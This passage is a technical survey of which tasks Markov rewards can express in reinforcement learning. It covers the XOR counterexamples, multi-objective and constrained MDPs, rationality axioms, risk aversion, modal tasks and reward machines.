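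Constraining only the fringe is enough to make every bad policy worse than every good one, even though most bad policies are outside the fringe. Any policy that isn't optimal can reach an optimal one through a series of single-state changes, none of which lowers its value. If every optimal policy were bad, such a path from a good policy would have to leave the good set, and the first policy outside it would be in the fringe. But the constraints make every fringe policy worse than the good ones, so this step would lower the value. Some optimal policy must therefore be good. Any bad policy can be improved in the same way until it reaches that good optimum, and the last bad policy on the path is in the fringe. The original policy is worth no more than this fringe policy, so it is worth less than every good one.

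For XOR, the fringe contains both bad policies. The constraints are V(12) = V(21), V(11) + ε ≤ V(12) and V(22) + ε ≤ V(12). Adding the two inequalities and using V(12) = V(21) gives V(11) + V(22) + 2ε ≤ V(12) + V(21). But V(11) + V(22) = V(12) + V(21), so ε can't be positive, and the algorithm correctly finds no reward.

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, describes the same problem geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its discounted visits, and a scalar reward with a pass mark is a flat boundary with good policies on one side and bad ones on the other. Such a boundary exists exactly when the regions spanned by the good points and by the bad points do not overlap. In XOR, the four policies are the corners of a rectangle, with the good ones at opposite corners. The line between the good corners crosses the line between the bad ones,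 so no flat boundary separates them. In the unreachable-state case, a good policy and a bad policy are the same point, and Miura excludes such tasks from the start as inconsistent.

### How hard the search is

The algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. With four states and three actions, each policy has eight variants that differ in one state, so two good policies have at most 16 fringe policies, compared with 79 bad policies in total. In their appendix, Abel and colleagues bound the size of the fringe by the number of actions times the number of good policies. This omits a factor for the number of states, but the corrected bound is still polynomial.

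Policy orders and trajectory orders need one constraint for each comparison that Alice makes. The running time is polynomial in the number of comparisons, but that number can be very large if she wants to rank every policy or trajectory. For example, a grid of 25 squares with four moves has about 10¹⁵ deterministic policies.

These results assume that a reward can take any numerical value. If Alice can use only a fixed, finite set of values, Abel and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable reward exists can be NP-hard. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists think there isn't one. The proof covers policy orders with rewards of 0 or 1 that depend on the state the agent arrives in. It works by turning a logic puzzle known to be NP-hard into a reward-design problem.

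The puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of conditions. Some conditions require at least one of three variables to be true, and the others require at least one of three to be false. In the corresponding environment, the agent makes one choice and the run ends. Two actions lead to terminal states, and Alice's ranking forces the rewards of those states to be 0 and 1. For each variable, another action leads with equal probability to a state for "true" or a state for "false". Alice ranks this action strictly between the first two, so exactly one of its two states must have a reward of 1. Each condition becomes an action that leads with equal probability to the "true" states of its three variables. Ranking this action above the one with reward 0 ensures that at least one variable is true, while ranking it below the one with reward 1 ensures that at least one is false. Finding the rewards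 is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle.

In the short version of the paper, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2022) suggest that if the algorithm finds no reward, Alice can use that result as a diagnosis. It can show that the states she has chosen leave out something the task depends on, such as the robot's direction of travel in the ring task.

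### One reward for several environments

Alice may not know which environment Bob will face. If she has a finite list of candidates with the same states and actions, she can combine their constraints into a single linear program and look for one reward that works in all of them. Such a reward may not exist, even if each environment has a suitable reward of its own.

Abel and colleagues prove this with two environments, X and Y, that have the same three states. From the start state s0, either action leads to s1 or s2 with equal probability. After that, in X, a1 keeps the agent where it is and a2 moves it between s1 and s2. In Y, the effects of a1 and a2 are swapped. Alice wants the agent to take a1 in s1 and a2 in s2, and doesn't care what it does in s0. In X, this behaviour takes the agent to s1 and keeps it there, so a reward of 1 in s1 and −1 in s2 realises the task. In Y, the same behaviour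 takes the agent to s2 and keeps it there, so the two rewards have to be swapped, and no single reward on states realises the task in both environments.

Abel and colleagues conclude that Alice has to know precisely which environment Bob will inhabit, but their proof shows this only for rewards that depend on the state alone. If rewards can also depend on the action, Alice can give a reward of 1 for a1 in s1 and for a2 in s2, and 0 otherwise, which realises her task in both X and Y. They acknowledge the restriction and suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that depend on actions, but give no example.

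### How often random tasks fail

XOR could be a contrived exception, so Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are. They generated random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies, and ran their algorithm on each one. Each data point is the share of 200 tasks that some reward could realise, in the equal sense and in the range sense. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and random transition probabilities, and each task had two acceptable policies.

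They varied six factors one at a time: the number of actions, the number of states (from two to six), the discount factor, the number of good policies (from one to five), the randomness of the transitions, and the spread of the good policies (how much they differ from one another). To control the spread, they picked one policy at random and built the next by flipping a weighted coin in each state. If it came up heads, they replaced the action there with a random one.

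In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward. Rewards could realise more tasks in the range sense than in the equal sense. The share of tasks that a reward could realise fell as the number of good policies grew. It also fell as those policies became more spread out, which Abel and colleagues call perhaps the most striking trend. They warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

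Both declines are unsurprising given the rule about allowed actions. If every policy reaches every state, a reward can realise a task in the equal sense only if the good policies are all the possible combinations of some allowed actions in each state. Two policies meet this condition only if they differ in exactly one state. With four states and three actions, that is true of 324 of the 3,240 possible pairs, or 10%. A set of five policies can never meet it, because the number of combinations is a product of four factors, each 1, 2 or 3, which cannot equal 5. The more states in which two policies differ, the more in-between combinations Alice would have to accept along with them.

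The experiment shows, as Abel and colleagues say, that failures are not confined to contrived examples, but it doesn't measure how often a designer would run into one. People don't choose policies at random, and many ordinary tasks, such as reaching a goal by any shortest route, are combinations of policies that a reward can express.

Their other experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward that the linear program produces. It used the four-by-three grid world with a goal square, a fire square and one wall. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.65 and slipped to each side with probability 0.175. Alice's two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, they chose a safe move at right angles to the agent's route and relied on a slip to carry it forward.

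The learner used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state from experience. Abel and colleagues trained it for 250 episodes of ten steps, 50 times with the designed reward and 50 times with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. They measured how closely the learned policy matched the nearer of Alice's two policies in the states it would visit. The learner quickly reached an acceptable policy with the designed reward, but levelled off slightly below a perfect match with the usual one.

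This result is less impressive than it may look because the linear program received the acceptable policies as input. As Abel and colleagues point out, the designed reward therefore already contained much of the answer. They also say that neither reward is better, since the two convey different objectives. The experiment does show that an ordinary learner can use a reward produced this way.

### The reply from the axioms

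Abel and colleagues suspected that axioms of rationality could explain which tasks Markov rewards cannot express. Bowling and colleagues later supplied the axioms and used them to answer both two-state counterexamples.

They reply to the unreachable-state case by rejecting Alice's preference. They hold that her preferences between policies must follow from her preferences between the histories those policies produce. π21 and π22 produce the same histories, so she must be indifferent between them, but she isn't. The case therefore breaks an assumption about what a preference between policies means, not one of the five axioms. One of Pitis's axioms also rules out such preferences. The reply is convincing, especially since Alice can restore the preference by giving s1 some probability of occurring.

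XOR violates temporal γ-indifference, the axiom that putting the same transition in front of two futures multiplies the difference between their utilities by a factor that depends only on the transition. Bowling and colleagues show this using a single first action, but it is clearer with both. Let A be the future in which the agent takes a2 in s1, and B the future in which it takes a1 there. After a1 in s0, Alice prefers A. Since the factor can't be negative, A must have a higher utility than B when each is taken by itself. After a2 in s0, she prefers B, so B must have the higher utility, which is a contradiction.

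Miura suggests instead that tasks of this kind violate independence. On this account, only discounted visits matter, so an even chance of π12 or π21 is the same gamble as an even chance of π11 or π22. Independence would then require Alice to value that gamble both as highly as a good policy and as little as a bad one. Bowling and colleagues treat different histories as different outcomes, so the two gambles differ and the tasks do not violate independence.

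In their version, Alice can give every good two-step history a utility of 1 and every bad one a utility of 0, so her preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It is therefore not irrational to want a robot to circle a building in either direction without turning back. Her preferences fail only the axiom that makes the reward Markov, and Bowling and colleagues note that a simple addition to the state fixes the XOR case.

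## Constraints, several objectives, risk and options kept open

Unlike XOR, some goals that combine several objectives violate independence or continuity, and for those it doesn't help to remember more of the past.

### Ranking policies by several values

*Reward is enough*, by Silver and colleagues, claimed that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and risk-averse utilities. It treated multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough*, by Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), disagreed. Skalse and Abate describe its case as based on qualitative arguments and biological evidence. They ask a narrower, mathematical question about which ways of combining several rewards a single Markov reward can reproduce.

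In this set-up, the agent has k Markov rewards, R₁ to R_k, perhaps for speed, safety and not scuffing the walls. Each policy has an expected return under each reward, written J₁ to J_k. A rule uses these returns to rank all stationary policies, including stochastic ones. A single reward reproduces the rule if it ranks all the policies the same way in the same environment with the same discount.

Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward reproduces the ranking, then a weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + w_kR_k also does. The proof relies on a policy's value being a linear function of its discounted visits. If two policies have the same k values, the rule ranks them equally, so the single reward must also give them equal values. Because the stochastic policies fill a solid region in the space of visits, any change in visits within that region that leaves all k values the same also leaves the single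 reward's value the same. A linear function with this property must be a weighted sum of the other k.

For example, suppose a robot makes one choice, between sweeping and delivering, and each earns 1 under its own reward. If the robot sweeps with probability p, its values under the two rewards are p and 1 − p. Ranking policies by the lower of these values puts p = 0.5 first. A single reward of a for sweeping and b for delivering gives the value ap + b(1 − p). This is linear in p, so it is highest at p = 0 or p = 1, unless a = b, in which case all policies tie. So no single reward ranks p = 0.5 above every other policy.

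The theorem resembles a result that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose a group and its members all maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In the theorem, the objectives take the place of the members. Skalse and Abate needed a separate proof because Harsanyi assumed finitely many outcomes and considered every lottery over them, whereas there are infinitely many trajectories and policies produce only some of the lotteries over them.

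They apply the theorem to four rules:

| Rule | Which policy ranks higher | When a Markov reward can reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | The one with the higher J₁; if these are equal, the higher J₂; and so on | All rewards that distinguish between policies rank them in the same order or in exactly the reverse order |
| Worst case | The one whose lowest value is higher | One objective has the lowest value under every policy |
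| Threshold count | The one that meets more thresholds | Each threshold is one that all policies meet or all policies miss |
| Constrained | The one with the higher J₁ if either misses the threshold for J₁; otherwise the one with the higher J₂ | R₁ and R₂ rank policies alike, or all policies meet the threshold, or none does |

The exceptions in the last column are cases in which at most one of the objectives affects the ranking.

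The negative result for the lexicographic rule depends on having to rank stochastic policies. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so a large enough weight on the first objective will rank them all correctly. Suppose their J₁ values are either equal or at least 0.01 apart, and their J₂ values span at most 5. The reward 1,000R₁ + R₂ makes the smallest nonzero difference in J₁ count for at least 10, which outweighs any difference in J₂. Stochastic policies can differ in J₁ by arbitrarily little, so no finite weight works for all of them. A single reward is therefore enough for a designer who knows the environment and only has to rank its deterministic policies. This restriction helps less with the worst-case rule, because its best policy may itself be stochastic, as in the sweeping example.

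The theorem also assumes that all objectives have the same discount. Skalse and Abate cite work by Pitis, Duncan Bailey and Jimmy Ba, who showed that even a sum of objectives can require a policy that changes over time if the discounts differ. Suppose a robot chooses at every step between a reward of 1 with a discount of 0.9 and a reward of 2 with a discount of 0.5. Discounted to the start, the two choices are worth 1 and 2 at the first step, 0.9 and 1 at the second, and 0.81 and 0.5 at the third. The robot should therefore choose the second reward for two steps and then switch to the first, although its state never changes.

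### Constraints on expected returns

In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises one expected return while keeping others above set thresholds. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives the example of a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while maintaining economic productivity. Another example is a self-driving car that must balance safety, efficiency and comfort.

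Szepesvári uses an environment with two states, left and right, to show how these problems differ from ordinary MDPs. In the left state, the agent can stay or move right. In the right state, it can only stay. Moving earns 1 under the main reward r₀ and −1 under the second reward r₁. Staying earns 0 in the left state and 1 in the right state under both rewards. The discount is 0, so only the first step counts. The expected r₁ must be at least 0.

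Suppose the agent starts in the left state with probability 0.8 and moves from there with probability q. Its expected r₀ is then 0.8q + 0.2, and its expected r₁ is −0.8q + 0.2. The constraint holds if q is at most 0.25, so the best policy moves from the left state a quarter of the time and earns 0.4. The only deterministic policy that meets the constraint never moves from there, and it earns 0.2. If the agent starts in the left state with probability 0.6, the best q is 2/3. The best behaviour in the left state therefore depends on the starting probabilities. In an ordinary MDP, a single deterministic policy is best for every starting state.

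Replacing the constraint with a penalty and maximising r₀ + λr₁ does not give the right answer for any fixed weight λ. In the left state, moving then earns 1 − λ and staying earns 0. If λ is below 1, the agent always moves and breaks the constraint. If λ is above 1, it never moves and earns half of what it could. At λ = 1, all policies tie, including those that break the constraint, so the agent has no reason to choose q = 0.25.

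Adjusting the multiplier λ during learning can work. The learner raises λ while its policy violates the constraint and lowers it otherwise. Szepesvári argues that λ must change faster than the policy. In his simulation of a problem with one state and two actions, the policy settled at the right mixture when λ changed faster, but kept swinging between the extremes when λ changed more slowly. He says that nearly all papers on learning in constrained MDPs that use two speeds wrongly make the policy change faster. When the method works, the learner maximises a single scalar at each moment, but that scalar keeps changing.

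Memory doesn't change what the agent can achieve in a constrained MDP. For any history-based policy, we can construct a stationary policy that chooses the actions in each state in the same proportions, counted by discounted visits. For example, if the history-based policy makes four discounted visits to the hall and turns left on three of them, the stationary policy turns left there with probability 0.75. Szepesvári proves that the two policies have the same discounted visits to every state-action pair, so they have the same expected return under every reward.

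This also corrects Skalse and Abate's explanation of their result on the worst-case rule. Their rule compares expected returns, so the agent may need to randomise but doesn't need to remember how much of each reward it has collected. They suggest that it may need a changing policy because its best choice can depend on those amounts, which would be true if the rule used the lowest return within a single run.

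Randomising can be hard to justify in practice because it raises questions of accountability and explainability. But if only deterministic policies are allowed, even deciding whether any of them meets the constraints is NP-hard. Szepesvári proves this using the problem of finding a route through a network that visits each of N places once and returns to the start. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it leaves the start. A deterministic policy has a return of exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ) only if it comes back to the start every N steps, visiting every place once along the way. Two thresholds, one on the reward and one on its negative, force the return to equal this value.

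### Thresholds and acceptable policies

Miura accepts a policy if its return under each reward meets a threshold, and maximises nothing. This can express XOR with two rewards. In both states, a1 earns 0 under each reward, while a2 earns 1 under the first and −1 under the second. With γ = 0.9 and thresholds of 2 and −8, a policy passes if its discounted count of a2 uses is between 2 and 8. That count is 4.74 and 5.26 for the two good policies, and 0 and 10 for the bad ones.

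Miura proves that this method works for any set of deterministic policies, provided that no good policy has the same visits as a bad one. It needs at most as many rewards as there are bad policies. Each deterministic policy is a corner of the region that all policies fill, so a flat boundary can always separate any one bad policy from the good ones.

The proof does not cover stochastic policies, and this omission matters for XOR. A policy that flips a fair coin in each state makes 5 discounted uses of a2, so it meets both thresholds. Yet half the time it chooses the same action for both states, which is what Alice wanted to rule out.

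### How constraints violate the axioms

Bowling and colleagues use a small example to show that constrained problems can violate both independence and continuity. The agent chooses L or R twice, and the four possible histories have total rewards (r₁, r₂) of (1, −1) for LL, (0, −1) for LR, (1, −1) for RL and (0, 1) for RR. Alice wants the highest expected r₁ with an expected r₂ of at least 0, and prefers anything that meets this constraint to anything that doesn't.

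Let A be an even chance of RL or RR. The table compares A with LL, first on their own and then after mixing each equally with RR.

| Option | Expected r₁ | Expected r₂ | Meets the constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| LL | 1 | −1 | No |
| Half A, half RR | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half LL, half RR | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

Alice prefers A to LL because LL breaks the constraint. But when each is mixed with the same alternative, both mixtures meet the constraint, and she prefers the one with LL because its expected r₁ is higher. This violates independence, under which mixing the same alternative into both options cannot reverse a preference.

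For continuity, the published example treats RR as breaking the constraint, but RR has an r₂ of 1, so it meets it. The argument works if LL is the worst option instead. Let B be an even chance of LR or RR, whose expected r₁ and r₂ are both 0. Alice prefers A to B and B to LL. Continuity then requires a probability p at which she is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and LL otherwise. The gamble's expected r₂ is p × 0 + (1 − p) × (−1) = −(1 − p). This is negative for every p below 1, so the gamble breaks the constraint and she prefers B. At p = 1 the gamble is A, which she prefers to B, so no value of p makes her indifferent.

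Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained MDPs do not always fit their notion of a goal. A defender of the reward hypothesis might go further and call such preferences irrational, and the hidden-coin argument gives some support for this. Suppose a coin toss gives Alice RR on tails and, on heads, whichever of A and LL she chose in advance. She chooses LL because, averaged with RR, it meets the constraint. Then she learns that the coin landed heads. Now LL breaks the constraint and she wishes she had chosen A, although she knew when she chose that the coin might land heads.

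Szepesvári, in contrast, treats constraints as an ordinary part of what people want. He says it is almost a tautology that the problems we want to solve are usually easiest to specify with several objectives.

Which view is more convincing depends on what the expectation averages over. If Alice runs a thousand robots that share an energy allowance, she can stay within it by sending half of them on LL and half on RR. Learning that one robot is on LL gives her no reason to change the plan. Her goal concerns the whole fleet, and the conflict with independence comes from describing it one robot at a time. But if a single robot runs once, and a negative r₂ stands for injuries, the constraint is hard to defend, because it would permit a harmful run on the grounds that a harmless one might have happened instead. In that case it is fair to call Alice irrational for limiting an average, though not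 for wanting a limit. Szepesvári's virus example is closer to the single robot, since a government cannot average one epidemic with others that didn't happen.

### Giving up continuity alone

If preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not necessarily continuity, a list of utilities can still represent them. Melvin Hausner proved this in 1954. One compares the first utilities in the two lists, then the second ones if the first are equal, and so on. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend the theorem to sequences of events. Adding a version of memorylessness gives

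u(t·h) = r(t) + Γ(t)u(h),

where u and r are now lists of numbers. Γ(t) is a matrix that takes the place of the discount, and it lets later utilities in the list depend on earlier ones but not the other way round.

Hausner's theorem does not determine how long the list has to be. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough if there is a single kind of unsafe outcome and Alice puts safety first. That is, she prefers any safe lottery to any lottery with a chance of the unsafe outcome, however small. The first number is a plan's chance of remaining safe, and the second is its expected reward, which she considers only if the chances are equal. She prefers a plan that is safe with probability 0.991 and earns nothing to one that is safe with probability 0.990 and earns a million.

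Lexicographic preferences may be extreme, but planning for them is easier than planning with constraints. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that some deterministic stationary policy is best from every starting state, as in an ordinary MDP. They attribute the difference from constrained MDPs to independence, which lexicographic preferences satisfy and constraints can violate. The proof requires every multiplier on the diagonal of Γ to be below 1. The theorem as stated therefore does not cover their own safety model, which does not discount the chance of remaining safe.

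Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that objectives that cannot be traded off at all may be uncommon in practice. They also note that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed, as the large weight on R₁ was above.

### Aversion to risk

A risk-averse person might prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble has the higher expected return. Economists usually model this with a concave utility function f, where each extra unit of return adds less utility than the one before. If f is the square root, the guaranteed 5 has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66.

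Skalse and Abate prove that a designer cannot build the standard risk-averse utilities into a Markov reward when the discount factor is at least 0.5. If G₁ is the return under a Markov reward R₁, no other Markov reward R₂ has a return that always equals f(G₁) when f is an exponential, quadratic or isoelastic utility (isoelastic utilities include the logarithm). Their theorem is that if two Markov rewards rank all trajectories the same way, their returns satisfy G₁ = bG₂ + a for constants a and b, with b positive.

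An increasing f preserves the ranking of trajectories, so a reward with return f(G₁) would rank them exactly as R₁ does. By the theorem, its return could then differ from G₁ only in scale and zero point, so it would also rank gambles as R₁ does, with no aversion to risk.

Three transitions x, y and z with rewards 0, 1 and 4 under R₁ show why the theorem holds. Repeating y forever has the same return as a trajectory of x's and z's in which z makes up a quarter of the discounted visits. Such a trajectory exists when γ is 0.5 or higher, because the discounts 1, γ, γ², … can then be divided between x and z in any proportion. For γ = 0.5, this follows from the fact that every fraction can be written in binary. If R₂ ranks all trajectories the same way as R₁, these two must also have equal returns under R₂, so y's reward under R₂ must also be a quarter of the way from x's to z's. Equalities like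 this one fix all the rewards up to scale and zero point.

Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem requires a discount of at least 0.5, but it fails when the discount is very low. Suppose γ = 0.1 and three actions in a single state have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The first step at which two trajectories differ decides which is better, because it creates a gap of at least 1 and all later steps together can make up at most 0.22 of it. Changing the reward of 2 to 3 raises that limit only to 0.33, so the ranking stays the same, but the new returns are not a rescaling of the old ones. This exception matters little in practice because designers almost always set the discount above 0.5.

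The theorem covers all possible trajectories, including ones that the environment doesn't allow. If the environment is a tree, so that only one path leads to each state, the state determines the whole history and a Markov reward can produce any f(G₁). Skalse and Abate set this exception aside because the designer would need to know the environment in detail to write such a reward, and the reward wouldn't work in a different environment.

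### What memory can repair

The exception for trees suggests a more general solution. The designer can add the running total of past rewards to the state and make each new reward the change in f. If f is the square root, rewards of 4 and then 5 take the total from 0 to 4 to 9, so the new rewards are 2 and 1, which add up to √9 = 3. If the agent discounts, the state must also include the time so that the designer can cancel the discount. The new reward is Markov on the larger state, and maximising its expected sum maximises the expected value of f. Silver and his co-authors were therefore right that scalar rewards can represent risk-averse utilities, but only if the state records enough of the past.

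This repair only partly works for some other risk objectives. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent whose score is its average return minus four times the variance. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. It should choose the opposite of what it received, because its total is then always 1, for a score of 1. Always choosing 1 gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.5. A policy that cannot remember the first reward cannot choose its opposite. Bowling and colleagues attribute this failure to temporal γ-indifference and fix it by adding to the state.

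The larger state allows a Markov reward that makes the right policy optimal, but it cannot reproduce the whole ranking, because a variance penalty also violates independence. Suppose the score is the mean minus the variance. A guaranteed 0 then has a score of 0. An even chance of 0 or 2 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so its score is also 0. If each option is mixed equally with a guaranteed 2, the first becomes an even chance of 0 or 2, which still has a score of 0. The second becomes a three-quarters chance of 2 and a one-quarter chance of 0, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75, so its score is 0.75. Independence requires the two options to stay tied after this mixing, and they don't.

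With enough memory in the state, a reward can express any objective that gives each history a utility and averages these utilities. A constraint on an expected return is not such an objective, because whether LL is acceptable depends on how likely the other histories are. Even if the state included the entire history, adding up rewards would still give each history a fixed utility, and preferences based on expected utility always satisfy independence. The constrained preferences above violate independence, so no reward can reproduce them, however much memory the state includes.

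If a limit instead applies to each run separately, such as a maximum of ten units of energy per delivery, the state can record how much energy the robot has used so far, and the reward can penalise going over.

### Keeping options open

The instruction "You should always be able to return to the start" concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it ever does so. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, after the philosophical term for what is possible or necessary. They represent these tasks with a reward R(s, a, T) that depends on the transition probabilities T as well as the state s and action a.

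In any one known environment, the designer can express a modal task as an ordinary Markov reward, because T is fixed and the designer can work out the reward for each state and action. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward ranks policies correctly in every environment, unless the modal reward doesn't actually depend on T. Both halves of the theorem follow almost directly from the definitions, so its importance depends on how much one minds designing a new reward for each environment.

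For example, suppose the delivery robot's office door opens from both sides in one building but locks behind the robot in another, so that it stays in the office if it tries to leave. Alice gives 1 for reaching the office and subtracts 2 for entering any room from which the robot cannot get back to the hall. In the first building, a policy of always going right earns 1 and a policy of always going left earns 0. In the second, always going right earns −1, so always going left is better.

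Yet each policy produces the same trajectory in both buildings. The robot that always goes right enters the office, stays there and never tries the door. Any reward based on what the robot has done therefore ranks the two policies the same way in both buildings. This includes rewards that depend on the whole history, so adding memory does not solve the problem.

For a fixed building, Alice could list the rooms from which the robot can return. Skalse and Abate object that this goes against the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let an agent pursue a task in an environment the designer doesn't know. They also give a practical reason for wanting modal tasks. The real world may be more dangerous than the simulation an agent was trained in. Telling the agent to avoid states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one leaves more margin for error than telling it to avoid only the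 unsafe states.

Skalse and Abate sketch a way for the agent to learn for itself what is possible. Alongside its main task, the agent uses Q-learning to estimate how well it could do at a second task, such as getting back to the start. The method then multiplies the main reward by a number that is 0 wherever the start is out of reach and approaches 1 as the estimate for the second task grows. The agent still receives one number per step, but this number changes as its estimates improve. Skalse and Abate expect the method to converge in small environments, but they have not implemented or tested it.

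## The case for adding memory: reward machines and regular languages

In the coffee errand and XOR, the right reward for a step depends on what happened earlier, so adding memory helps. Researchers in automated planning were working on such rewards in the 1990s, two decades before the first reward machine.

### Rewards attached to formulas

In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove consider a robot that should be rewarded for delivering coffee only if someone has asked for it, perhaps within the last few steps. They accept that a designer can make such a reward Markov by recording enough of the past in the state, but object that doing this by hand takes considerable cleverness, especially if the enlarged state space has to stay small.

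Bacchus and colleagues therefore had the designer describe the rewarded behaviour in a temporal logic and used an algorithm to enlarge the state space. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for describing properties of sequences, with operators such as next, always, eventually and until. They used a version with operators about the past, such as previously, once and since, because a reward should depend on what has already happened. The designer writes a list of formulas and attaches a number to each. At every step, the agent receives the number attached to each formula that its history so far satisfies.

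Writing a task this way forces the designer to choose between readings that sound alike in English. Suppose the goal is to reach the office. Rewarding "in the office" gives the robot a reward at every step it spends there, and so a reason to stay. Rewarding "in the office, and never there before" gives it a single reward, on its first arrival. Rewarding "in the office now or at some earlier time" gives it a reward at every step from its first arrival onwards, wherever it goes next. Formulas can also add up to a graded reward. If three formulas each give a reward of 1, the first for coffee one step after the request, the second for coffee within two steps and the third for coffee within three, the robot receives a total of 3, 2 or 1 depending on its speed.

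The algorithm works backwards through each formula. For example, "in the office now, and in the kitchen at some time before" is true exactly when the robot is in the office and "in the kitchen at some time so far" was true one step ago. The only extra fact to track is whether the robot has been to the kitchen, and the algorithm attaches that fact to each room. A follow-up paper, *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997), added temporal variables to the state for the same purpose.

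Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues in Toronto later replaced the list of formulas with an automaton that the designer can draw directly. They called it a reward machine in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They argued that an artificial agent cannot perceive reward in the world, so somebody has to program the reward function, and there is little reason to hide the program from the agent. An agent with access to the machine can use its structure to learn faster. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues then connected the two approaches in *LTL and Beyond* (2019) by compiling formulas into reward machines. Toro Icarte and colleagues tidied the definition in a longer 2020 paper, published in a journal in 2022.

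### The parts of a reward machine

A reward machine that pays plain numbers consists of:

- a finite set U of machine states, including a start state u₀ and possibly terminal states, which end the episode;
- a finite set Σ of event symbols;
- a transition function δ, where δ(u, σ) is the next machine state after symbol σ in state u;
- a reward function ρ, where ρ(u, σ) is the reward for symbol σ in state u.

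A labelling function L connects the machine to the environment. It maps each environment transition (s, a, s′) to a symbol, which is the set of events that occur on that transition. With two events, coffee and office, there are four symbols: neither, coffee only, office only, and both.

Suppose the machine is in state u when the agent takes action a in state s and lands in s′. The labelling function gives the symbol σ = L(s, a, s′). The agent receives the reward ρ(u, σ), and the machine moves to state δ(u, σ).

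*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses essentially this definition, but others differ slightly. In the 2018 definition, labels depended only on the state the agent had reached. Camacho and colleagues let them depend on the whole transition, which makes it easier to label events such as movement. Toro Icarte and colleagues call a machine that outputs numbers as rewards "simple". In their general version, each machine state instead supplies a Markov reward function R(s, a, s′), which applies while the machine is in that state.

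A Mealy machine's output depends on its state and the latest input, while a Moore machine's output depends only on its state. Simple reward machines are Mealy machines, apart from their terminal states. The choice between the two can affect how many states a task needs. Suppose a robot repeatedly patrols four places in order and earns a reward of 1 each time it completes the round. A Mealy machine needs four states, one for each place the robot may have to visit next. A Moore machine that outputs numerical rewards needs a fifth, because the state that gives the reward for a completed round has to differ from the state in which the robot is waiting to start one.

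A person usually supplies the labelling function by programming a detector for each event. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, instead trained a system to learn the labels and the machine together from raw observations and rewards. In small navigation tasks, it generally earned more reward than agents with an ordinary recurrent neural network, though it was given the correct number of event symbols. Wrong labels or a wrong machine cause errors even when a correct machine exists for the task.

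### Coffee, then office

In this version of the coffee errand, the robot starts in the hall, and the episode ends as soon as it enters the office.

Suppose the rewards are Markov, so they depend only on the robot's location and move. Let L be the discounted reward for the two-step trip from the hall to the kitchen and back, and let x be the reward for entering the office. The table compares three plans under these rewards and under a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 for reaching the office after getting coffee.

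| Plan | Return with location-based rewards | Return with the machine, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the office | x | 0 |
| One trip to the kitchen, then the office | L + γ²x | 0.81 |
| Back and forth to the kitchen forever | L/(1 − γ²) | 0 |

With location-based rewards, the return for the correct plan is a weighted average of the other two:

L + γ²x = (1 − γ²) × L/(1 − γ²) + γ² × x.

A weighted average can't exceed both of the numbers it averages, so the correct plan, the errand, can at most tie with both of the others. For example, let γ be 0.9, with a reward of 1 for entering the kitchen and 5 for entering the office. Circling forever earns 5.26, the errand earns 5.05 and going straight to the office earns 5. If the office reward is raised to 6, going straight there earns the most, with 6 against 5.86 for the errand and 5.26 for circling, and no value in between makes the errand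 best.

This result is stronger than the earlier one that no deterministic stationary policy over rooms can carry out the errand. Even when the robot can remember everything it has done, at least one of the two alternatives earns at least as much reward as the errand.

The reward machine in the right-hand column has three states:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: no coffee yet | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
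| u₀: no coffee yet | office | end | 0 |
| u₁: has coffee | office | end | 1 |
| u₀ or u₁ | anything else | same state | 0 |

The robot enters the office on its third step, so the reward of 1 has a discounted value of 0.9² = 0.81. The other two plans never produce this reward. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' version, the building also contains decorations, and stepping on one ends the episode with no reward. Adding that rule requires one more event but no more states.

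### Rewards and policies on the product state

The machine's reward is not Markov over rooms alone, but it is Markov on the product state, which is the pair (s, u) of environment state and machine state. If the agent takes action a in (s, u), it reaches (s′, u′) with probability

p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

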